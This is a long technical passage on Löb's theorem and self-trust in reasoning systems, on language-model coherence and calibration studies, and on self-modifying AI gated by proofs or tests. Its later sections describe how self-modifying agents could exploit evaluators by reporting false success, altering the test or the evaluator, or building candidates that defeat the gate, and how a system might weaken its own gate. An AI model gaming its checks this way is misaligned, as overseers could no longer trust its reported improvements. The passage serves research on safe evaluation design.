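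A stronger demand for logical knowledge is that the probability of "every number has this property" be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Any P that meets this requirement and gets simple calculations right gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such a P, because "P(φ) = 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Logical inductors do not meet the requirement, since they remain uncertain about PA's consistency.

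Payor's lemma requires much less logical knowledge than its general statement suggests. The proof uses weak distributivity only once, for the tautology x → (Bx → x), and D1 only once, for the short theorem at line 3. An agent with limited abilities could meet both requirements. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 requires far more, because its agent must accurately estimate the value of the best combination of actions before working out what that combination is.

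## Language models and next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, the network calculates the probability that this token comes next. A simple routine picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything a chatbot writes, including proofs, comes from repeating this process. Developers set the network's numbers, called weights, by training it to predict a huge amount of existing text. They then adjust the weights by rewarding some continuations more than others.

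The probability that a word comes next is different from the probability that a statement is true. After "Suppose, for a contradiction, that the square root of 2 is", a good predictor gives "rational" a high probability, although the resulting statement is false. The probability of a whole sentence is also a poor guide to its truth. It is the product of token probabilities, so a long true sentence usually gets a much lower probability than a short false one. A fact with ten common wordings also has its probability divided among them. In logical induction, prices track truth because a share in a true sentence pays a dollar. Training on existing text rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Later training often rewards correct answers, which brings the two kinds of probability closer but does not make them the same.

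### Four readings of a language model

Whether Löb's theorem applies to a language model depends on what counts as the model's conclusions. The table compares four candidates with the requirements of Löb's proof.

| What counts as a conclusion | Claims about its own conclusions | Diagonal sentences | Derivability conditions | Self-trust as a statement inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's numerical output | no | no | no | no |
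| a statement to which the model gives a high probability | yes, in English | yes, in English | no | yes |
| a statement the model writes when reasoning in text | yes, in English | yes, in English | no | yes |
| a statement whose proof passes a formal checker | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A single run of the network is a fixed sequence of arithmetical operations on lists of numbers. It contains no sentences or rules of inference, so the question of self-trust does not arise. PA can prove by calculation which probabilities the network outputs for a given text, but the proof takes place in PA, not in the network. A single run is limited in a different way. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that one run of a transformer, the standard network design, can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits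 can solve, if its numerical precision is limited. A model that writes out intermediate steps can solve some problems beyond this limit, because each new token starts another run.

One can treat token probabilities as beliefs by asking the model whether a statement is true and taking the probability of the token "yes" as its probability for the statement. English can describe these probabilities, even in sentences about themselves such as "You give this sentence a probability below 0.9". But D2 fails for threshold belief even when the probabilities obey every law of probability, as the engineer's did. D1 would require a model that gives φ a probability of at least 0.9 to give at least 0.9 to the statement that it does so. The evidence is mixed on whether models can identify such facts about themselves. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one experiment found that a model predicted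 its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. A study of 21 models found no such advantage when they reported their own judgements of grammar.

When a model reasons in text, φ can count as a conclusion if the model would assert it when asked. A capable model can write out the diagonal sentence L and all twelve lines of Löb's proof, but doing so doesn't make it a reasoner of type 4. In that proof □ stands for provability in PA, so the proof limits PA and not the model's assertions. A model's assertions also vary with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the random choice of tokens, so it has no single set of conclusions to which the derivability conditions could apply. A model can write "whatever I conclude is true" and carry on as before, whereas a theory that proved this about itself would prove every sentence. Even after contradicting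 itself, a model still answers most questions as it otherwise would.

A single conversation may nevertheless contain every premise that Löb's argument needs. If a user describes the island of knights and knaves, and the model accepts both the native's remark and the student's confidence about the exam, roughly ten easy inferences lead it to write that the student will pass. As with people, the theorem does not determine whether the model will make these inferences or reject a premise.

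In the fourth arrangement, the model only proposes proofs, and a program such as Lean checks them. Löb's theorem applies literally to the checker's theory. The model may miss many theorems, so the set of statements it gets accepted need not be closed under modus ponens. But every accepted statement is a theorem of the checker's theory, so improving the model cannot get that theory's self-trust schema accepted unless the theory is inconsistent. The checker can still accept a proof that a weaker theory, such as PA, is sound. The validity of an accepted proof also doesn't depend on the model's reliability, as with the Lean proofs about FairBots.

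### How consistent models' answers are

The second and third readings do not satisfy the derivability conditions, and researchers have measured how far models are from the logical consistency these conditions presuppose. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model's outputs can be interpreted as degrees of belief only if they are coherent. The paper distinguishes a strong test of coherence, in which the model gives probabilities for related events in separate conversations, from a weaker one, in which it gives them all in the same conversation.

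The simplest check is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied it to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. The deviation from 1 was 0.293 for probabilities taken from the first token of the answer and 0.122 for those the model stated in words. The model therefore has at least two candidates for "its probability", and they break the rule to different degrees. Jev, a system designed to output probabilities for decisions, deviated by 0.064, but its probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true, added up to about 1.14.

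A more demanding check uses the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) · P(B) + P(A | ¬B) · P(¬B).

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on cases where they had to infer the unknown B from the context, and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. It was also a sign that the model's answer was wrong, so checking for coherence can tell a user that an answer may be wrong even if they don't know the right one.

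Language models are almost never exactly coherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no combination of model and subject area satisfied four required inequalities for more than 0.206% of the pairs tested. The tolerance was only one part in a hundred million, though, so the figure is little guide to the size of the errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) had already described systematic deviations in GPT-4's probability judgements that resemble those found in people.

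Yes-or-no answers come closer to being closed under logic but are still far from it. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions. Each family asked about one logical situation in different forms, and the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 answered consistently across 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini across 60.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left GPT-5.4's rate unchanged and raised GPT-5.4-mini's only to 61.7%. Families with nested negations were the hardest, and GPT-5.4 was consistent on half of them. The questions came from templates, so the rates may differ for ordinary language. But Löb's proof requires a reasoner that always draws elementary consequences, and these models sometimes fail to do so even on short, artificial problems.

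### Whether stated confidence predicts accuracy

One can also ask a model how sure it is, and its stated confidence carries information about whether its answer is right. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) asked models factual questions about software development. Every model was more accurate on the answers it was more confident about, though every model was also overconfident. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. This explains some of the evidence.

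A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline.

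A small model's stated confidence can be almost uninformative about whether its answer is right, even when its token probabilities are informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence did.

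In the test closest to a tiling agent's situation, a model estimated its chances of finding proofs it did not yet have. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, then give each a probability of success. These probabilities averaged 0.617, but the observed success rate was 0.103. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

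The design makes overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick those it overrates. Anyone who let the model choose its own tasks would face the same effect. The experiment also measured whether the model would find a proof, whereas the self-trust schema corresponds only to whether a proof is right once the model has found it.

### Self-checking with limited error rates

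A model that cannot guarantee that its conclusions are correct may still improve them by checking. The NeurIPS paper *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied this in transformers small enough to train from scratch many times. The models solved multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles step by step. The same network that produced each step then labelled it correct or incorrect, and tried again if the label was "incorrect".

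Their theorem concerns a simplified task with n steps, in which accepting one wrong step ruins the answer. Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is correct, e₋ the probability that the model rejects a correct step, and e₊ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Without checking, the answer is right with probability μⁿ. With checking and unlimited attempts, the probability that an accepted step is correct is

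μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is at least μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. A checker that accepts steps at random has e₋ + e₊ = 1, so any checker better than chance helps. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct, and the checker rejects 30% of the correct ones and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Then 87.5% of accepted steps are correct, and the chance of getting all ten steps right in a ten-step argument rises from 11% to 26%.

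In the experiments, checking helped some models and harmed others. On multiplication problems whose larger number had six to eight digits, it raised the accuracy of one version of the model with 16 million weights from 65.2% to 76.7%, but lowered that of the corresponding model with 1 million weights from 52.7% to 44.6%. The smaller model wrongly rejected 37.6% of correct steps and wrongly accepted 3.8% of incorrect ones, so it easily met the theorem's condition. But real models have a limited number of attempts, and a model that fails once on a step is likely to fail on it again. Yu and colleagues point out that false rejections then do more harm than false acceptances, because they use up attempts.

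Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct final answers, raised accuracy without improving the checker overall. For a model with 4 million weights on the same problems, false rejections fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but false acceptances rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. Accuracy with checking still rose from 62.2% to 77.0% because the proposed steps had improved. Better results after training therefore do not prove that a model has become better at finding its own mistakes.

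Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of self-checking, because the model never has to assert that everything it accepts is true. Acceptance only has to be evidence of correctness, and the researchers used a reliable external checker to measure how good that evidence was. They leave open how far their results apply to large language models.

### Claims of formal limits

The online note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* argues that incompleteness results apply to a language model only insofar as it works as a theorem prover, and that this is rarely the right way to see it. A language model isn't a first-order theory, and its "consistency" has no clear formal definition. The four readings support this view for Löb's theorem. Three recent papers nevertheless derive limits on AI systems from theorems in logic and computability, though their arguments differ in how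 closely they require the system to resemble a theorem prover.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers an infinite sequence of ever larger systems. A system's capability is the probability that it can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each system keeps every ability of the one before, so capability never falls. Because capability also cannot exceed 1, the gains from one system to the next must eventually shrink towards zero. The proof is correct, but the same is true of any bounded quantity that never falls. The gains could still grow for the next fifty systems, and the success rate could still approach 100%.

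The logical part of the paper assumes that each system Sₙ contains a consistent theory Tₙ with enough arithmetic and a computable list of axioms. Sₙ solves a sentence of arithmetic if Tₙ proves or refutes it. By Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem, Tₙ leaves some sentence undecided, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove its own self-trust schema. Majumdar concludes that every system leaves some task unsolved. But he says only that the tasks Sₙ solves include the sentences Tₙ decides, so Sₙ may also solve sentences that Tₙ leaves undecided. His conclusion follows only if Sₙ can solve no sentences except those Tₙ decides.

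The limit also changes as the systems grow. Let Tₙ be PA together with the first n true sentences in some list of all sentences of arithmetic. Each Tₙ leaves something undecided, but every sentence is decided by some Tₙ, so no single task has to remain unsolved forever. The main difficulty in applying the result to actual language models is that nobody has identified a consistent theory inside one that determines what it can answer. The result therefore describes an idealised system, or the proof checker in the fourth reading.

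Zhang and colleagues start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. They propose that the corresponding threshold for self-improving AI is introspection, which they define as a program's ability to simulate its own code for a limited number of steps.

Their construction uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. For every computable function f that turns any program into a program, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. Let f turn each program p into one that simulates p for at most T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of p. The theorem then gives a program that simulates, evaluates and modifies its own code. This program proves nothing about its own soundness,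 so its existence doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

The paper conjectures that this ability is necessary for sustained self-improvement. A theorem in the appendix supports part of the conjecture. If a finite program can compute any change to its own code without outside help, it must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for expanding that description, because no finite text contains a complete copy of itself as a proper part. According to a second theorem, such a program can turn itself into any program. But under the paper's definitions, a program's current code determines its next version. The proof instead uses an operator that runs through all possible texts, so it shows what someone could reach by choosing the operator, not what a given program will reach.

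They conclude that current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold, and call this an architectural assessment that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. Their reasons include the lack of evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. But if an operator gives an agent a copy of its weights, the theorem about necessary structure no longer applies, because it assumes that the program gets no such help. Whether that theorem applies therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

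Zhang and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle by asking only for approximate trust in a successor over T steps. In one variant, the program may change itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is worthwhile. This variant works as a theorem prover, so Löb's theorem applies to its axioms. Zhang and colleagues state that the variant's changes are the best possible if its axioms are consistent. That conclusion requires the axioms to be sound, at least for statements about which change is better, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

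Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, need no theory inside the system, only that it is a program. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

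Their theorem is that no accurate and trusted system has human-level reasoning. The proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always halt, meaning they finish on every input. The researchers construct a program G that receives another program P and a purported record of A's calculation about P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise, G stops at once.

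If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly judged that P halts. But A can never judge that G halts. If it did, running G on its own code and the record of that judgment would require G to output something different from its own output. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, so they solve a problem that A cannot.

People's advantage over A comes from assuming that A is accurate. A may well be able to prove "if A is accurate, G always halts", but it cannot give the verdict that G halts. The people are in a similar position to someone who accepts the soundness of PA and proves its consistency in a stronger theory. If A does make mistakes, their argument has a false premise, and G may run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. Training a new system to recognise G does not remove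 the limit, because the same construction gives a new program for that system.

The difficulty also arises when the question is whether a program halts within a time limit. For any number T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate system needs almost T steps to reach that verdict. Another version requires A to be calibrated rather than perfectly accurate. If A answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual probability of halting must lie within 0.25 of p, and the same must hold for "does not halt". If such an A always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which A always abstains.

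Unlike Löb's theorem, this result requires no axioms or rules of inference, only a program that never errs. It can therefore apply to a language model that is not connected to a proof checker. The view that incompleteness matters only for theorem provers is too narrow if it is meant to cover arguments of this kind. Current models make false claims, so they do not meet the definition of accuracy, and the theorem does not limit which problems they can solve. It matters to a designer who wants a system that never makes a false claim, because such a system must abstain on G.

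## Self-modification approved by tests instead of proofs

A program that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a very strict rule that requires the program to prove a rewrite is useful before adopting it. Later systems test rewrites instead. Löb's theorem causes problems for Schmidhuber's rule but not for tests, which have other limits.

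### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current software. Schmidhuber calls the statement to be proved the target theorem. Utility is typically the total reward the machine will receive in the rest of its life. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

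If the machine leaves its software alone, the searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later. The target theorem accounts for this, so proving it shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. He argues that this should not worry us because humans could not do much without a proof either, but humans can try a change and measure the result.

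### The Löbian obstacle in the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares analysed the Gödel machine using a simpler model. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof, in a theory T, that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the alternative. If the default is to continue as an agent of the same kind, the model is essentially a Gödel machine.

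Suppose this machine considers replacing its proof searcher with a slightly different one that uses the same theory, T. The value of the switch depends on the rewrites the new searcher will lead to. To approve them before seeing their proofs, the machine would need the self-trust schema for T, so it faces the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle remains even if the new searcher finds the same proofs in half the time, because finding them sooner helps only if acting on them is beneficial.

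The target theorem also requires the switch to be strictly better than carrying on. The machine cannot prove that T is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the unchanged searcher will happen on a proof that relies on an inconsistency in T and leads the machine to take the best possible action. Carrying on would then be as good as any alternative.

Both arguments are reasons to expect that the machine will rarely, if ever, prove a rewrite useful. They do not contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies to rewrites that the machine has already proved useful.

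### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Even without the Löbian obstacle, proving that a change improves a working AI system is extremely hard. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. The tool sounds useful but may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. The paper therefore replaces the proof with a test gate, which accepts a modification only if it passes specified measurements.

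The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of agents. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and puts it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

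The new agent does not have to beat its parent, because a change that brings no immediate benefit may make a later improvement possible. A low score only makes the agent less likely to become a parent. The agents cannot change the language model's weights, the benchmark or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two simplified versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and in the other, each change built on the latest agent instead of one from the archive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that a descendant of the system has since reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot.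 The descendant used a different language model, so its higher scores do not show that its self-modification was better.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks will also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because the agent modifies itself by editing its own code, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Certificates with a limited risk of error

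A change can raise a test score by luck, and a system that tries many changes will keep some of the lucky ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk by requiring a certificate, a test result strong enough to make a mistaken acceptance improbable. The system has to commit to the candidate, the scoring rule and the permitted probability of error before it sees the test data.

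In one version of the test, the current program and the candidate work on the same randomly drawn examples, and the test counts only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are 20 such examples and the candidate gets 15 of them right. If it were no better than the current program, its probability of getting 15 or more right would be at most about 0.021, the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. This is below an error allowance of 0.025, so with that allowance the candidate passes.

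Using the same allowance every time would not limit the total risk. In 40 independent tests of useless candidates, the chance of at least one mistaken acceptance could be as high as 64%. The system can instead halve the allowance after every attempt:

| Attempt | Error allowance | Total so far | Wins needed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 | 16 |
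| 4 | 0.003125 | 0.046875 | 17 |

The allowances never total more than 0.05, however many attempts follow. The probability of making at least one mistake is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the system has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a candidate that is not an improvement. This holds even if earlier results influence which candidates the system proposes next, provided each test is valid given everything that came before. Failed attempts also use up their allowances.

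The drawback is that later candidates need ever stronger evidence. From the sixteenth attempt on, winning all 20 examples would not be enough, and the system would need more data. One schedule that Wu and colleagues suggest sets the allowance for attempt k at 0.05/[k(k+1)]. These allowances also add up to 0.05 but shrink more slowly.

In simulations where the true value of every change was known, a system that accepted any change with a positive result on eight examples made at least one mistaken acceptance in 76.5% of runs in one setting. A system can avoid mistaken acceptances by rejecting every change, so the 5% guarantee does not imply that the system will improve.

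The guarantee covers only the chosen score, whereas Schmidhuber's target theorem compares the machine's whole future with and without the change. The guarantee also requires that candidate modifications cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of used allowances. Otherwise, a modification could pass by changing the test.

### Evaluators that change

Some tasks have no automatic test. A program can run code to see whether it works, but scoring a scientific paper takes a reviewer. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses AI reviewers and lets them improve alongside the agents whose work they judge.

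The search runs in epochs, with one fixed evaluator grading all the agents' work in each. Meanwhile, the system develops candidate evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. For papers, the anchor consists of past decisions to accept or reject, and for mathematical proofs, of human grades for solutions to Olympiad problems. At the end of the epoch, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every grade that depended on the old evaluator, because keeping them would mean comparing agents by two different standards.

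A more lenient evaluator would raise the agents' grades, but it can replace the current one only if it agrees better with the known answers. Measured scores are estimates, so a worse evaluator could still be accepted. If every estimate is within η of the evaluator's exact score on the anchor, a replacement can lower that score by at most 2η. For example, if estimates are accurate to two percentage points, the loss is at most four points.

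On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the system's best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The coding result is better evidence of improvement because coding tasks are scored by running the code, whereas a panel of AI reviewers decided which papers to accept.

The anchor also cannot detect every fault. Evaluators tended to favour AI-written work, so Iacob and colleagues added another objective. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI authors, but agreement with the anchor was no longer the only criterion for choosing an evaluator.

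### Proof agents with an external checker

Mathematics has a fixed standard of correctness, and Lean can apply it automatically. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that write Lean proofs and rewrite their own methods, prompts and tools. A separate program that the agents cannot change keeps the scores.

An agent that can rewrite the code that reports its results could report success on a problem it has not solved. If the system relied on such reports, it would favour agents that made them. The external program therefore ignores the agents' reports and uses Lean to recheck every proof against the original statement. It rejects the placeholders `sorry` and `admit`, which stand in for missing proofs, and any command that could replace the required theorem with an easier one. The agents' code runs in separate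 processes on copied files, so it cannot interfere with the checker.

The best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, up from 12.7% for the first agent. During that run, the system removed problems that all agents could solve and added new ones, which eventually became harder. In a comparison run with a fixed set of problems, the best agent reached 32.0%.

Lean verifies that each accepted proof is correct, but it does not prove that a change to the agent is an improvement. The evidence for improvement is still a score on a limited number of problems.

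### Why Löb's theorem does not apply to a test gate

A test gate runs a program and compares numbers. Its verdicts are not sentences from which it draws further conclusions, so the derivability conditions do not apply. The gate can accept a program because it scores well, without proving that the program is better. A system can therefore accept a successor that uses the same gate without proving that all of the successor's later decisions will be right.

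A designer may still want to prove something about the gate in a theory such as PA. PA can prove that every accepted program scored higher than its predecessor on these 100 tasks, because the gate's code checks this before accepting a program. The proof does not need the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. The broader claim that every accepted program is better in general usually can't be proved, but this is because it is false, not because of Löb's theorem.

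### Candidates that depend on the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no program that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject every other candidate modification.

The gate V receives the current program p and a candidate q, and accepts or rejects q. A program's score is 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. V is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

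Let p be a program that outputs 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code, gives a candidate q that runs V on p and q and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so V is not sound.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so V is not complete.

V always halts, so one of these cases must occur.

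The result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Scoring higher than p is such a property. Moser and colleagues say that their mathematical tools are classical. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. The candidate is a simple model of a system that learns to exploit its evaluator.

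In a weaker version of the task, a search program only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates, if the list contains any, and it may read the code that produces the list. The program still cannot always succeed, because the list can contain a candidate that is an improvement only if the program does not choose it.

Random decisions do not help either. Suppose a gate uses coin tosses and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could simulate every sequence of tosses and accept when the gate's probability of accepting is at least one half. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

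Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a system that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorem does not cover gates that consult a human, because Moser and colleagues do not treat such a gate as a computable procedure.

A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. The theorem guarantees only one bad candidate for each gate, so it does not show that a useful gate will fail often. A system that cannot predict the gate's verdict may never propose that candidate.

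### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

The argument fails once the gate measures only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Moser and colleagues limit how long each candidate runs, how many candidates there are and how long each takes to generate. A search program can then run all the candidates and return the first whose time-limited score is higher than the current program's. It finds an improvement if one exists within the limits, and it never returns a candidate that fails to raise this score.

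A candidate can no longer compute the verdict by running the search itself and then do the opposite, because the search takes longer than the time limit for a single candidate. A candidate that attempts this runs out of time and scores 0.

This guarantee concerns the time-limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues describe a sequence of programs that shows how. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

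| Update | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program faster at one task but unable to solve another, which it would have solved only after the time limit. The gate correctly accepts all five updates by its own measure, but the final program solves half as many tasks as the first. No candidate refers to itself or exploits the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

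### Passing validation when the set of candidates grows

Validation tests a program on examples that were not used to train it. If a system can keep enlarging the set of programs it chooses from, a good validation score may be poor evidence that the chosen program will do well on new examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate this growth with programs that sort numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any assignment of labels to d + 1 different numbers. Once the system can use polynomials of degree 19, one of them will classify 20 different validation examples correctly, even if the labels are random.

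The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples for which a set of predictors can match every possible assignment of two labels. Here it is d + 1, and it grows without limit if the system can always raise the degree.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system has a general learning guarantee exactly when the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, with enough independent examples from any fixed source, the system will very probably perform nearly as well as the best predictor in that set. Limiting the flexibility of each version separately is not enough, because the versions together may still be able to match any labels. Without the guarantee, a system may do well on data from some sources, but no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

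The proposed Two-Gate rule sets two conditions for replacing the system's current predictor. The candidate must belong to a set of predictors that has limited VC dimension and was fixed before the system saw the validation data. Its validation error must also be lower than the current predictor's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the difference between validation error and true error for every predictor in the set. Suppose ε is two percentage points and τ is one. The candidate's validation error must then be at least five points lower. Sampling error can account for at most four of those points, so the true error falls by at least one. If the true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the set has a true error of 10%, the system can accept at most 20 changes.

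Wu and colleagues' certificates account for the number of attempts, and each attempt uses new random draws. Under the Two-Gate rule, a system can reuse validation data because ε covers all the predictors in the set at once.

The rule also has to stay in force, but a system that benefits from more flexible predictors may have a reason to weaken it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to pass another gate. They do not claim to have solved how to protect that second gate.

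### Modifications that carry proofs

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues for returning to proofs in self-modifying systems. Programming languages that let a program change how the language itself works are reputed to be impossible to reason about, which Amin attributes to a lack of practical checking. Proof checkers are now practical for large systems. Language models can propose a modification together with a proof that it preserves the properties the designer wants, and only the proof checker has to be trustworthy.

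In Amin's example, a program can change how its interpreter, the program that runs it, applies functions. The first item in brackets is normally a function, so (+ 1 2) gives 3 and (2 3 4) is meaningless. One proposal makes a number in first place multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It comes with a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before gives the same result, so the gate accepts it. The gate rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, which has no such proof because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

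The gate's criteria can change too, but only through another gate one level up. The proofs are about the interpreter, and the checker stays fixed, so no proof has to show that the checker's theory is sound. A proposal to replace the checker with one that uses the same theory would face the Löbian obstacle if its proof relied on the new checker's future verdicts.

Moser and colleagues show that every sound proof gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list all the improvements that a given proof system can prove, but no computer can list all real improvements. Confirming that q improves on p requires knowing that p never outputs 1, and if p runs forever, no finite run can establish this. If a sound proof system missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would complete it, and a computer could then list all real improvements, which is impossible.

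| | Proof gate | Test gate |
|---|---|---|
| What acceptance establishes | the statement in the proof | a result on the tested cases, and with a certificate a probable improvement in the chosen score |
| What this depends on | sound axioms and a correct checker | suitable test cases and an evaluator that candidates cannot alter |
| Characteristic error | rejecting improvements that it cannot prove | accepting changes that only improve the test result |
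| Successor with the same gate | hard to approve by relying on its future proofs | acceptable if it scores well, with no guarantee about its later decisions |

Requiring a proof before each change guarantees only the statement proved. In Wang and colleagues' model, the system makes a change only after formally proving that it immediately raises utility, but this utility may depend on a limited set of examples. A change can therefore have a valid proof and still make the system worse on new examples.

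Designers can also require both a proof and a benchmark. Amin's gate would accept an extension that preserves all the old results but adds nothing useful, and a benchmark could show that it brings no improvement. The proof of conservative extension rules out changes to the old results, including changes the benchmark could miss because none of its tasks involve them.
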